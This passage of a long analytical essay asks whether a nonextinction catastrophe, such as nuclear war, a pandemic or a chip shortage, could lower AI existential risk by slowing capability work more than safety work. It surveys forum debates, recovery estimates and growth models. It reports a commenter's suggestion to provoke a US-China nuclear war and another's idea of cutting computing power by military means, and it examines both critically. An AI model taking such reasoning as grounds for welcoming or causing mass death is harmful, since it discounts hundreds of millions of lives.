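The survivors could also rebuild successfully but end up with a worse political order. A contributor to *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, since a war could contribute to other dangers that cause extinction or to the "lock-in of permanent awful regimes". The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the most important very long-term effect of a nuclear war might be on the values of the civilisation that recovers, including whether democracies or dictatorships develop powerful AI.

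Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering, and sees no loss in lives that never begin, may have reason to fear a catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* says that today's politics are more democratic and peaceful than they were in the past or might have been, so disrupting them could do more harm than good. The essay treats the question as far from settled.

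An invented example shows how these possibilities can reverse the result. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a good future without a disaster. A disaster that kills 500 million people gives safety researchers more time, which raises the chance to 54% if civilisation recovers and its politics are no worse than before. But suppose there is also a 3% chance that civilisation never recovers, and that one recovery in five produces a worse political order, such as rival military governments rushing to build AI, in which the chance of a good future is only 40%.

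| What the calculation includes | Chance of a good future | Change from 50% | Expected future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for safety research | 54% | +4 points | +400 trillion |
| Also a 3% chance of never recovering | 52.4% | +2.4 points | +238 trillion |
| Also a worse political order after one recovery in five | 49.7% | −0.3 points | −34 trillion |

The last figure in the second column is 0.97 × (0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 40%). With all three effects included, the disaster is bad. But if only one recovery in ten leads to a worse political order, the chance of a good future is about 51% and the disaster is good again. The conclusion changes when that rate is roughly 17.5%, and nobody knows enough about politics after a global catastrophe to say whether the true rate is higher or lower.

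The 2011 estimates leave the same uncertainty. If we ignore politics, the disaster in this example becomes harmful once the chance of never recovering exceeds about 7.4%, and the estimates range from 2% to 20%.

In the bottom row, the war is bad because it reduces the expected number of future lives by 34 trillion. The 500 million people it kills add about 0.0015% to that loss. Someone who opposes the war for this reason agrees with most people that it is bad, but gives almost no weight to the deaths, which most people would mention first.

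### The exchanges of 2011

LessWrong members had discussed the idea that a catastrophe could be good before Yudkowsky wrote about growth. In a 2011 comment on an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, one member was surprised that another commenter had raised nuclear proliferation as a concern. He did not see how a nuclear war could end humanity, and he thought such a war would give people "more time to think and less ability to do with respect to AI".

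He was also confident that the survivors would rebuild. He expected most of the world's information to survive, and he thought the survivors would waste less effort than modern societies do on signalling, luxury and competition over existing wealth. He believed they would be productive and cooperative because they had to be, and would get from slide rules to mass transit and solar power "in no time".

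Someone asked whether he was arguing that it would be rational to cause a catastrophe that killed, say, half a billion people and disrupted society but did not threaten humanity's existence. "Not at all," he answered. "Most bad things aren't existential risks." He explained that something is bad if it makes matters worse on balance, even if it doesn't make them worse in every respect. He had rejected one argument against nuclear war, but he still thought preventing it was a good idea. The questioner said his original wording could use some work, and he did not disagree.

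His answer in effect rejects the claim that events matter only because they change the order in which technologies arrive. He accepted that a war might help with AI but still counted it as bad, because he gave weight to other things. His optimism about rebuilding also weakens any such benefit, because survivors who regain modern technology very quickly gain little time to think.

Another member came closer to the full argument in the comments on the Singularity Institute appeal. This person was unhappy to say it, but wrote that a nuclear war or another catastrophe short of extinction would probably "overall reduce existential risk", because people would have more time to think about such risks while they rebuilt society. But the member suspected that trying to cause a war for this reason was "not a winning strategy".

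Other members doubted the premise. One thought it more likely than not that humanity would rebuild a technological society, but very plausible that it never would, which would matter because humanity needs advanced technology to escape extinction in the long run. He also seriously doubted that collapsing civilisation was the most efficient way to reduce existential risk and added, apologising for being selfish, that he would die in the collapse and did not want to. In another reply, a member questioned whether the extra time would be worth much, since people might think less clearly after a war.

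One participant worried that the death and suffering caused by nuclear war give people a strong motive to conclude that it must also increase existential risk, and that some might overcorrect for this bias and conclude the opposite. The participant thought that anyone who feared that preventing nuclear war and reducing existential risk could conflict should admit it instead of rationalising the conflict away.

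### Dumber politicians and Roman technology

In 2013 several readers of Yudkowsky's post on growth tried to show that his reasoning led to absurd conclusions. One asked whether friendly AI has a better chance in worlds with dumber politicians, an anti-intellectual culture, or fewer people trying to spread rationality. The same reader also asked how much time anyone should spend on such questions, and how much time on deciding that.

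Another reader applied Yudkowsky's half-joking remark about surviving worlds to the Federal Reserve. The reader suggested that its apparent mistakes might have saved everyone, and that in the worlds where it managed the economy properly, an AI had already turned the Earth into computing material. The reader found this especially compelling for Japan, which had two decades of stagnation and a famous robotics industry. Someone else objected that uncertainty about the economy is not the same as a physical split between worlds, but conceded that small quantum events long ago could have produced large differences by now.

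One commenter wrote that if humanity had stayed at Roman levels of technology forever, it would never have had to worry about unfriendly AI, but that this would not make it a good thing. Someone replied that if everyone received computers bigger than the universe, equipped with "halting oracles" (imaginary devices that solve problems no real computer can), humanity would die within hours. The same person doubted that implausible extremes were a good way to argue.

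The reply is fair, because neither extreme shows what a slightly poorer or slightly richer version of the present world would do for AI safety. The Roman example is also weak because permanent Roman technology would be a case of Bostrom's "technological arrest", which someone who values the long-term future above everything else would reject. The single-priority view might instead recommend a Roman world that lasted another thousand years and then caught up, provided it was more likely to get safety first. On Bostrom's figures, a delay that long would take up only about a millionth of a billion-year future.

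The question about politicians is harder to dismiss because it concerns a limited, realistic change. Incompetent governments might hold back an AI industry by accident. They might also fund it recklessly, start wars or ignore warnings, so even someone who accepts the single-priority view has to estimate the net effect before welcoming such governments.

One participant in another LessWrong discussion accepted a conclusion much like the Roman one. Someone had said that if nobody were rich enough to do AI research, nobody would need MIRI, and a second person asked whether this became a general argument against technology. The participant agreed that it did, arguing that anyone who mainly cares about existential risk should see an end to all technological advancement as beneficial, because the average new technology increases that risk. Others disagreed, and one pointed out that a farming society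 would struggle to detect and destroy an incoming asteroid.

### Who has held the single-priority view

Yudkowsky came close to stating the view in his exchange with Christiano. He thought it very likely that future welfare depends above all on whether AI is friendly. If it does, economic growth today can have "astronomical effects" only by affecting AI work.

Christiano had said it was extraordinarily hard to imagine that a slight change in the amount of parallel AI research could matter more than whether the world was at war or at peace. Yudkowsky answered that moderately lower growth would not obviously lead to world wars. He also asked whether Christiano was being distracted by "the travails of one planet as a terminal value" (something that matters for its own sake), when he should consider what that planet could do for future galaxies.

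That question sounds like the single-priority view only when read alone. Yudkowsky's claim about growth was conditional and concerned only effects on an astronomical scale. It leaves open whether poverty and war also matter because of the suffering they cause. He also distinguished war from poverty, and he had not recommended causing even an economic slump.

A later LessWrong commenter assembled the stronger argument from four premises attributed to him: AI is coming very fast, safety research has almost no chance of succeeding in time, AI without the right goals will kill everyone, and the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The commenter concluded that anyone who believed all this should try to start an all-out nuclear war between the United States and China, which would probably not destroy humanity. The commenter added that MIRI could even move to New Zealand and continue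 its work afterwards.

Someone replied that a war would only delay the problem and would probably leave civilisation in a worse position to solve it. This person preferred to reduce the world's supply of computing power, by military means if necessary, and use the extra time for safety research, human enhancement and better government. They were unsure whether people at MIRI and LessWrong would welcome public speculation about measures as divisive as provoking a nuclear war, and thought many would prefer to discuss the subject in private. If so, public comments may understate how many people have taken the argument seriously, but they are still poor grounds for attributing it to anyone in particular.

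Other remarks fit the view less well. In 2011 the LessWrong user steven0461 reported that some people within the Singularity Institute seemed to have "pretty high estimates" of the return from efforts to prevent nuclear war. The contributor to *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thought that concern for future generations favoured work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological risks, but would judge measures to protect poor neutral countries from a nuclear winter mainly by ordinary costs and benefits, as a charity evaluator would. That calculation would be pointless if differential technological progress were the only priority.

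The participants in these discussions mostly held only parts of the argument. Some accepted that a nuclear war might reduce existential risk, and Yudkowsky gave AI enormous weight in judging the far future. The commenter who combined the premises and drew the conclusion about war was challenging someone else. The complete view therefore comes mainly from its critics, and little evidence suggests that many people have held it.

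### What an absurd conclusion can prove

A *reductio ad absurdum* is an argument that starts from someone's premises and derives a conclusion that nobody should accept. If every step is valid and the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, but the argument does not identify which one.

The reasoning depends on three premises, any of which could be false: the moral claim that the future outweighs everything else, the factual claim that a good future depends on the order in which technologies arrive, and the factual claim that some disasters would improve that order. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a war killing half a billion people would be bad. If she thinks the reasoning is valid, she can give a probability of at most 1% to all three premises being true together. She could do this by giving the moral premise a probability of 1% while being nearly certain of the other two,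 or by treating the three as independent and giving each about 22%.

Which premise she rejects affects what she has to accept in other cases. If she objects only that wars would not help with AI, she has to accept that a war would be good if it did help. Many people would find that almost as objectionable as the original conclusion, which suggests that they object to the moral premise, or to the way it leads people to add up lives. Someone else may accept the moral premise but doubt that AI will decide the future.

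A defender could also keep all the premises and accept the conclusion, arguing that people cannot grasp the difference between half a billion lives and ten thousand trillion, so their horror at the result is a poor guide. This reply challenges the intuition behind the *reductio*, but it doesn't show that a disaster would delay dangerous AI for longer than it would delay safety work. Without that premise, there is no reason to welcome a disaster.

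## Would a catastrophe delay dangerous AI more than safety work?

Almost any large catastrophe would disrupt AI research, but the argument for welcoming one requires it to disrupt safety work less. In the race model for 2013, a disaster that halved the speed of AI research would help only if safety research kept more than two-thirds of its speed. A disaster could also speed up AI research, for example by setting off an arms race, or change who builds the first powerful systems and how careful they are.

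### War and national races to build AI

In 2013 Brian Tomasik, whose main aim is to reduce suffering, argued in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that catastrophes could bring dangerous AI sooner. He expected almost every kind of catastrophe to make war more likely. War makes cooperation difficult and leads governments to develop technology quickly and take risks to get it first. He hoped for a compromise in which groups with different values would build powerful AI cautiously and make it serve them all. Countries at war or afraid of it would be more likely to build whatever kind of AI worked.

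His evidence was the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, in a project that employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War. India developed its weapons after conflict with China, Pakistan after its 1971 war with India, and Israel because of conflicts with its neighbours.

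The Second World War killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens and ruined much of the country's industry, yet the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. A disaster therefore need not stop a determined government from developing a dangerous technology within a few years. But we can't learn much about how often war makes such projects fail by looking only at countries that succeeded, and Germany never finished its own bomb.

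Tomasik also expected governments to build powerful AI or at least control it. Private companies have built the leading systems so far, but a major war would give governments an obvious reason to take them over. He was unsure how much harm a race would do, but guessed that it might make the future 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1000% worse in expectation.

Tomasik also described several ways a catastrophe might help, such as by giving people more time to think about the dangers of AI. But he pointed out that faster progress also helps people become wiser and monitor new technology, and that prosperity reduces hostility and lets more people think about such questions. He considered the net effect very unclear.

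A shared disaster might also teach countries to cooperate. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of campers cooperated when they faced a problem they had to solve together. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another such conflict. Yet Tomasik thought that wars usually lead to more wars, and that the Second World War would not have happened without the First.

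Some of his other suggestions were more speculative. Some political scientists think that oil and mineral wealth encourages dictatorship, so a civilisation that had to rebuild with fewer resources might be more democratic, though others dispute the theory. Survivors of a disaster might care more about suffering, but people in desperate conditions also have less energy for the suffering of others.

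In a note he added in 2015, Tomasik was less hopeful that preventing catastrophes is good for pure negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. He had come to think that some catastrophes, such as malicious use of biotechnology, could well kill everyone. These utilitarians would see an advantage in extinction because it would stop humanity from spreading suffering through space. Someone who values a large human future would see the same risk as a strong reason to prevent such catastrophes.

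He also wrote that people should never support catastrophes, even if they concluded the effects would be good. Many others care deeply about preventing these disasters, and he thought there were ways to improve the future that everyone could accept.

### Research during the Second World War

A war could speed up AI through military research. During the Second World War, the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development made one of the largest public investments in applied research in the country's history. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions it funded and found that the programme started clusters of technology companies and research across the country and increased high-tech employment and the founding of new firms. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because existing clusters attracted more people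 and companies.

If a future war led to a similar programme for AI, it could speed up capability work long after the fighting ended. Some of the money might go to safety, since an army needs weapons it can control. But a government at war wants results within months or a few years, which favours engineering over the long theoretical work that Yudkowsky thought safety required.

The American mainland escaped the destruction the war brought to much of Europe and Asia, so the study shows what generous military funding can do in a country whose factories and universities are intact. It doesn't show what would happen to research in a country that had lost them, or whether the war sped up or slowed down science worldwide.

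### Research during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers measure how a global disaster affects science. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey sent in April 2020 to 400,000 email addresses of scientists in the United States and Europe. Among the 4,535 faculty members or research project leaders who answered in full, the average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4, and research time had fallen by 24.4%.

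Scientists who needed laboratories lost the most research time. Biologists, chemists and biochemists reported declines of 30–40%, while fields such as mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics had the smallest declines. Most AI capability work and most safety work draw on these less affected fields. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that the pandemic slowed one much more than the other, though it did not cover researchers at AI companies.

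Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, repeated the survey in January 2021. Scientists' total working time was by then only about 4% below its pre-pandemic level, compared with 14% the previous April, but they had started fewer new projects. The roughly two-thirds who did no research on COVID-19 started 36% fewer, or about one fewer each than their usual three a year. The decline was similar in almost all fields.

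Gao and colleagues warned that people with strong feelings about the pandemic may have been more likely to respond to their survey, and that their results show correlations, not causes. They also did not ask about AI safety. But if safety still depends on new ideas, while companies can improve AI by scaling up existing methods, a disaster that discourages new projects would set back safety work more than AI development.

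AI research kept growing in 2020. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), researchers published 34.5% more AI journal papers than in 2019, after an increase of 19.6% the year before. Attendance at nine AI conferences almost doubled as most major conferences moved online. AIwire's *Latest 2021 Stanford AI Study Gives Deep Look* (2021) reported that global investment in AI rose by about 40%, from $48.8 billion to $67.9 billion. AI hiring in the United States fell for the first time, but Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021) took this as a sign of a maturing industry, since hiring rose in the rest of the world.

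These figures do not show what would have happened without the pandemic. Some of the papers from 2020 report work that researchers had finished earlier, and investment might otherwise have grown even faster. Still, the figures show no sign of the long delay that the argument depends on. If capability work continued at full speed in 2020, the pandemic could have made safety work more likely to be ready before dangerous AI only by speeding up safety work.

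Data on computing power cannot settle the matter. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimates that training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, doubled about every 10.7 months across 19 very large models from 2016 to 2022. The uncertainty range for that doubling time is about 8 to 26 months, so a delay of a few months in 2020 would be hard to detect.

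### How far these cases apply to a larger disaster

The pandemic and the Second World War were much smaller, relative to the world's population, than the disasters people have in mind when they make this argument. A war that killed 500 million people today would kill about 6% of humanity. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, a post on GiveWell's blog, Nick Beckstead (2015) collected estimates for the worst events in history. The Second World War killed 2–4% of the world's people, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 3–5%. The Black Death killed 17–45%, but it came centuries before modern science and industry, so it could not interrupt them.

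Progress continued after all of these disasters. Beckstead did not find this very reassuring, because nobody fully understands what caused the rapid progress of the last few centuries. He compared humanity to someone who knows little about trees and is trying to grow a sapling into a giant redwood. If a storm tore off 40% of the branches, this person could not be confident that the tree would reach its full height, even if it survived.

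COVID-19 also left power stations, chip factories and the internet working, so computer scientists could carry on from home. A nuclear war might destroy all three. It would probably delay AI far more than the pandemic did, but it would also affect safety researchers in ways the pandemic did not.

### Losing the chips

A disaster could most plausibly slow capability work more than safety work by disrupting chip production. AI developers need enormous numbers of advanced chips, most of which come from a few plants in Taiwan. A war that destroyed those plants could delay the largest AI systems for years. It would also slow safety researchers who experiment on such systems, but those who work on theory would need little more than paper, colleagues and an income.

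The length of the delay would depend mainly on the chip factories. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), training compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and March 2023. If a disaster cut the compute available for the largest models by 90%, and developers could then return to their old rate of growth, they would recover the loss in about 19 months. Even a 99% cut would delay them by only about three years.

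Developers could hardly return to their previous rate of progress if the chip factories were gone. They had sustained it by spending ever more on chips, and a ruined economy might not have the money either. The delay would then last until people had rebuilt the factories, trained workers and restored the trade in machinery and materials.

Some of the extra time might be lost later. If researchers used the shortage to find methods that get more out of each chip, AI could advance unusually fast once chips became plentiful again. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a shortage would also slow the search for them.

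In wartime, governments would also decide who received the remaining chips. They might take them from companies and give them to military projects, so a shortage that reduced total AI research could still leave the most dangerous part of it well supplied. The effect also depends on the kind of disaster, since a pandemic could kill a great many people without damaging any chip factories.

### Losing the people who work on safety

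Yudkowsky assumed that safety research depends on a few people thinking in sequence. If so, safety research has an advantage in a recession, but it is vulnerable to a disaster that kills people.

Suppose the theory of safety depends on five people, and a disaster kills one person in ten at random. The chance that all five survive is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. If the disaster kills half of humanity instead, the chance is about 3%. A capability field of 10,000 people would lose about 1,000 of them in the first disaster, and many of the survivors could take over their work. In reality, deaths would not be random. People in the same field often live in the same few cities, so a nuclear attack on one of those cities could kill a large part of both groups.

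The death of one member of a small team need not end its work, but it could delay that work by more time than the disaster gains. A successor would have to learn what the dead researcher knew, including anything never written down. Safety work is less fragile if it can be split among many teams, but that would make the claim that it is especially serial much weaker, and that claim is Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a slowdown to help.

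Safety work also depends on its donors. Van der Merwe and Stafforini reported in their newsletter *Future Matters* that the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX took away "one of the largest and most prominent supporters" of causes concerned with the long-term future. AI safety was one of those causes. Commercial AI had many more sources of money because investors expected to profit from it.

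The collapse of FTX shows that a financial shock can reduce safety funding while leaving the main sources of money for capability work in place. But FTX failed because of alleged fraud, not a general recession, so its collapse does not show how donors behave in a recession. A general crash could have the opposite effect if it scared investors away from AI companies while a few wealthy donors kept paying for safety research.

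### Facing the same problem in a worse world

If a disaster did give safety researchers more time, they and everyone who later decided how to use powerful AI would still have to live and work in the world it left behind. Beckstead thought this could cancel the benefit, even for someone who cares only about the long-term future. He expected civilisation to recover but described several ways the recovery could go wrong.

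Scientific progress depends on experienced researchers who pass on skills that textbooks don't contain, on students able to learn from them, and on institutions that support both. If a disaster struck the few regions where much of the world's best research is done, progress might stall for decades. Meanwhile, people could still use and spread existing weapons, and a second disaster could strike a weakened world.

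Open societies might also lose power to dictatorships. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia, for example, would heavily damage North America and Europe, where many of the world's democracies are. Beckstead thought superintelligent AI would be much more dangerous if it were built under an authoritarian government by "less capable and thoughtful scientists in a violence-prone world."

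A long period of stagnation might have this effect even without any deaths. In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, Karnofsky (2013) listed a failure to keep innovating among the most worrying threats to global progress. He thought people's values might change significantly if they stopped expecting the rising living standards they had become used to. This objection applies to Yudkowsky's endless recession, since an angrier and less generous public might take less care with AI.

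A year later, in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) gave some, but not overwhelming, weight to the argument that even slightly reducing the damage from a catastrophe would be hugely valuable because its effects could last so long. He also saw several reasons to think that making people generally better off and more capable reduces the risk of global catastrophe. If he was right, poverty increases that risk.

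Beckstead also considered the opposing argument that a catastrophe might set back industry more than science and social progress, leaving civilisation more mature by the time it could build advanced AI. He rejected this mainly because he thought it very hard to prepare for such a technology decades in advance, when nobody knows what work it will require or which parts other people will do anyway. Much of the preparation becomes easier as the technology gets closer. But competent people and good institutions will help whatever form the technology takes, and a catastrophe puts both at risk.

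He also doubted that the survivors would learn the right lesson from a disaster (people cite the 1918 influenza to argue for better protection against pandemics, but it did little to prepare them for nuclear weapons). He admitted that his overall judgement would be hard to justify formally.

His disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about when useful safety work can be done. If researchers can develop the necessary theory long before powerful AI exists, every additional year helps. If they have to wait until they can study systems similar to the dangerous ones, a delay in 2015 would mostly have added years in which they didn't know what to do.

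Beckstead's point about timing is weaker now than when he made it, because researchers can already experiment on capable AI systems, and extra years with such systems might be very useful. But if a catastrophe destroyed the data centres, safety researchers would gain time and lose much of what they need to study. An agreement to stop building larger systems but keep the existing ones available for research would give them the time without that loss.

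### Would civilisation recover?

The largest disasters might leave no later civilisation to benefit from the delay, though experts have generally thought extinction much less likely than mass death. In a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, which Tomasik cited, the median estimates were a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a billion people and a 1% chance that it would cause human extinction. For the biggest engineered pandemic, the estimates were 10% and 2%.

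Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse for the Forethought Foundation, asked whether the end of governments and industrial systems for food, water and power would lead fairly directly to extinction. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings, roads and the climate were unharmed, and very unlikely if 90% died in something like a nuclear war with severe cooling. She considered it fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people amid extensive damage. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

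One reason for her optimism is that survivors could live on stored food and other supplies while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. She also expected them to be spread over many places that would not all fail together. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about one in 3,000.

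This calculation is sensitive to both assumptions. If the same survivors form only eight groups of a million, the chance of extinction is 92%, although Rodriguez thought it implausible that so large a group would have a 99% chance of dying out. A local drought might not affect other groups, but a long nuclear winter or a new disease could harm most of them at once. She stressed that any such connection would make the true risk higher than she calculated.

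Survivors might still never regain modern technology. In another study, Rodriguez considered survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering. Several societies invented agriculture independently, so she expected the survivors' descendants to do so again if the climate allowed it. Whether they would industrialize again was harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think that ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think that Britain's industrial revolution depended on a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention.

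She guessed that, if history ran again, industrial society would take about 10,000 years to develop after agriculture. Survivors would have fewer accessible natural resources, but they could learn from the books, tools and machines left behind, which might make the process 3 to 90 times faster. Her best guess was therefore that they would take 100 to 3,700 years to rebuild industrial society, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

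She estimated the chance of recovery by treating natural extinction as the main danger during that time and putting its annual probability at one in 870,000, based on how long the human genus has existed. This gives a 99.99% chance of surviving 100 years and about a 96% chance of surviving 33,000 years, which is close to the 97% at the bottom of her range. The calculation does not include the chance that survivors destroy themselves in another war or that a permanent dictatorship takes control.

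Rodriguez published the study on stagnation more than two years after writing it, as an incomplete rough draft, and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. By then she had become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

Taken at face value, Rodriguez's figures help the argument for catastrophe. Leaving politics aside, the disaster in the earlier invented example became harmful only when the chance of never recovering exceeded about 7.4%, and her estimates imply a chance of at most about 3%. If she is right, the risk of never recovering would not be enough to make that disaster harmful, and the values and politics of the new civilisation would matter more. According to Tomasik, Carl Shulman, another writer on existential risk, also thought failure to recover from a nuclear war fairly unlikely,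 but suspected that changes such as a loss of liberal values could matter as much as extinction or more.

A complete collapse would also be a poor way to gain time for safety work. Safety researchers' unwritten knowledge would be lost once the people who remembered the old world had died, and the new civilisation would need centuries to rebuild the industries that make chips. If it followed the same path of development, it would reach powerful AI without having solved the safety problem.

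Surviving books might help safety work. A theory of safety can be written on paper, so people could in principle work on one for generations before they had rebuilt the chip factories needed to make dangerous AI. Rodriguez thought that with reasonably good farming one agricultural worker could feed five other people, so the labour would be available fairly early. But those five would also be needed to make medicines, tools and machines, and it is hard to see why they would choose to study the dangers of a technology that nobody alive had ever seen.

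## Does the overall speed of progress matter? Arguments and models from 2014 to 2026

A disaster that set back every kind of research by ten years would not change the order in which technologies arrive, so on the single-priority view it would make no difference to the long-term future. But the delay may be dangerous, and people would die during it whom better technology might have saved. Several philosophers and economists have tried to work out how much such delays matter.

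### The same events, only sooner

In 2014 Christiano, who had defended economic growth against Yudkowsky a year earlier, wrote an essay criticising a common argument for it. The argument is that progress has made humanity richer, healthier and better at solving its problems, so speeding it up must be very valuable. Christiano accepted this for people living in the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, but not for those who live later.

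His reason was that progress must eventually run out. Hanson had pointed out that even if growth continued at a hundredth of its present rate for only a hundredth of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to become worth far more than all of modern society. Our distant descendants will therefore live in what Christiano called a "saturated" world, where further progress makes little difference. Faster progress today would bring that world closer but would not improve it. He wrote that if someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been a lot more fun, but in the long run all the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

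Faster progress could still help if it made humanity more likely to survive until then. But Christiano thought people create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, so progress brings these problems forward at almost the same rate as it improves people's ability to cope with them. He put more weight on how fast people learn to solve problems relative to how fast they create them, and therefore considered differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as intellectual progress in general. He added that his argument did not depend on any view about AI and that he could have made it just as well in 1500.

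This changed his view of several good causes. He expected fighting poverty to help people for the next 200 years, but saw little reason to think it would improve the very long run. He thought understanding where AI is going was probably more important than getting there faster. In the comments, he guessed that progress in the social sciences does more to solve problems than to create them, and that progress in the hard sciences does the reverse.

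Christiano had also become more cautious about growth. In 2013 he had argued that a faster-growing world would reach each level of technology with better-educated people and after fewer wars. He now called such claims speculative. A slow-growing world is just as rich as a fast-growing one by the time it has the same technology, so anyone making such a claim has to show that a society benefits from the speed of growth itself, and not only from being richer. He did not go as far as the single-priority view, since he gave general progress some weight and was uneasy about harming people already alive for the sake of the future.

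One commenter objected that the timing of some dangers, such as an asteroid, a supervolcano or a visit from aliens, does not depend on how advanced humanity is, and that a more advanced civilisation would have a better chance of surviving them. Christiano put the combined risk below 0.01% a year. The commenter did not think this was small, because if progress continues for another thousand years, there is about a 10% chance that one of these events happens while the level of technology still makes a difference.

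Christiano replied that the length of the period doesn't matter. If humanity progresses one year faster, it avoids only one year's risk from these dangers, which is less than one chance in ten thousand. He also thought that anyone worried about natural disasters should prepare for them directly. On the commenter's assumptions, reducing the risk from such disasters by 1% for a year does about as much good as raising the world's rate of progress by 1% for a year. Since the world spends so little on these disasters, preparing for them should be much cheaper than speeding up progress.

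The answer is convincing for asteroids but less so for nuclear war. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a war could happen in any year, whatever researchers discover. If the yearly risk of a war that ends humanity's prospects is 0.1%, avoiding a year of that risk is worth at least ten times as much as avoiding a year of risk from natural disasters, using Christiano's figure for natural disasters.

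### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, provides the terms for this difference. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation. Examples are the risk from asteroids and, as long as countries keep large arsenals, the risk of nuclear war. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, and it does not depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom treated the creation of superintelligence mainly as a step risk. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, later called step risk "transition risk."

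Bostrom asked readers to imagine a lever that controls the speed of all large-scale development, including technology, politics and culture, while everyday life continues at its normal pace. If someone pulled it back, generations might pass without much change in how people live. A person worried only about state risks should push the lever forward if a safer era lies ahead. If some future step were certain to destroy humanity, it would be better to slow development or even reverse it.

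He thought present state risks were fairly low. The speed of development therefore matters mostly because it affects how well humanity has prepared for dangerous steps such as superintelligence, and extra years improve that preparation only if people use them well.

Suppose that state risks are 0.1% a year and that building superintelligence now would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, which leaves a 90% chance of avoiding one. A ten-year delay adds about 1% of state risk. If safety researchers use the time to reduce the step risk to 8%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.92, or about 91%, so the delay helps. If they reduce it only to 9.5%, the chance is slightly below 90%, and the delay does harm. To break even, they must reduce it to about 9.1%.

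The result changes if a catastrophe causes the delay. Suppose a major war leaves the world poorer and more hostile, so that state risks rise to 0.5% a year for the next decade. The decade then adds nearly 5% of state risk, and the step risk has to fall from 10% to below about 5.4% for the delay to reduce total risk. An agreement to slow AI and a war that slows it by the same amount can therefore have opposite effects on humanity's chances.

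### A model of growth and existential risk

Christiano expected faster progress to bring dangers and solutions forward together. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, built an economic model in which the solutions can catch up. The economy produces ordinary goods and also safety, meaning anything that lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe. The model's central equation gives the hazard rate, which is the risk of such a catastrophe in each period:

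*δ* = *δ*<sub>0</sub> × *C*<sup>ε</sup> / *H*<sup>β</sup>

Here *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety, and *δ*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly risk rises with consumption, and β measures how strongly safety reduces risk. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption and safety leaves the hazard unchanged, while doubling consumption and quadrupling safety halves it.

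Richer societies buy relatively more safety because extra consumption adds less to their well-being. For example, suppose a person's well-being is a fixed number minus 1/*c*, where *c* is their consumption. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers their well-being by about 0.01/*c*. A society ten times as rich therefore loses a tenth as much well-being from the same percentage sacrifice, and its members have slightly better lives to protect.

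The economist Charles Jones had already used this reasoning to explain rising spending on health. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, gives recent evidence for it. Drugs and medical devices have risen from about 2% of American patents to over 10%, and the cost of complying with major American social regulations rose from almost nothing in 1970 to about $1 trillion in 2018. These figures show that rich people pay more to protect their own lives and surroundings, but they are weaker evidence about existential risk. Anyone who pays to reduce that risk also protects everyone else, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

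In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises while technology is becoming more dangerous and people are still fairly poor, then falls as they spend more on safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. He suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils" near the top of the curve. If so, faster growth raises the hazard at first but gets people through the dangerous period sooner. The model also allows for a worse case, in which the hazard rises steeply with the size of the economy, safety research quickly becomes less productive, and humanity may be unable to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

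A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), gives a reason for speed that doesn't depend on richer people spending more on safety. Faster development means less time at each level of technology, and so less exposure to that level's dangers.

Suppose today's technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year for a century, more dangerous technology then carries 0.2% a year for another century, and after that people are safe. Their chance of surviving both centuries is about 74%. If they develop twice as fast, each stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 86%. If they stop at today's level, the chance is 37% after a thousand years and keeps falling towards zero. A short slump would do far less damage, but it would still add to the total risk.

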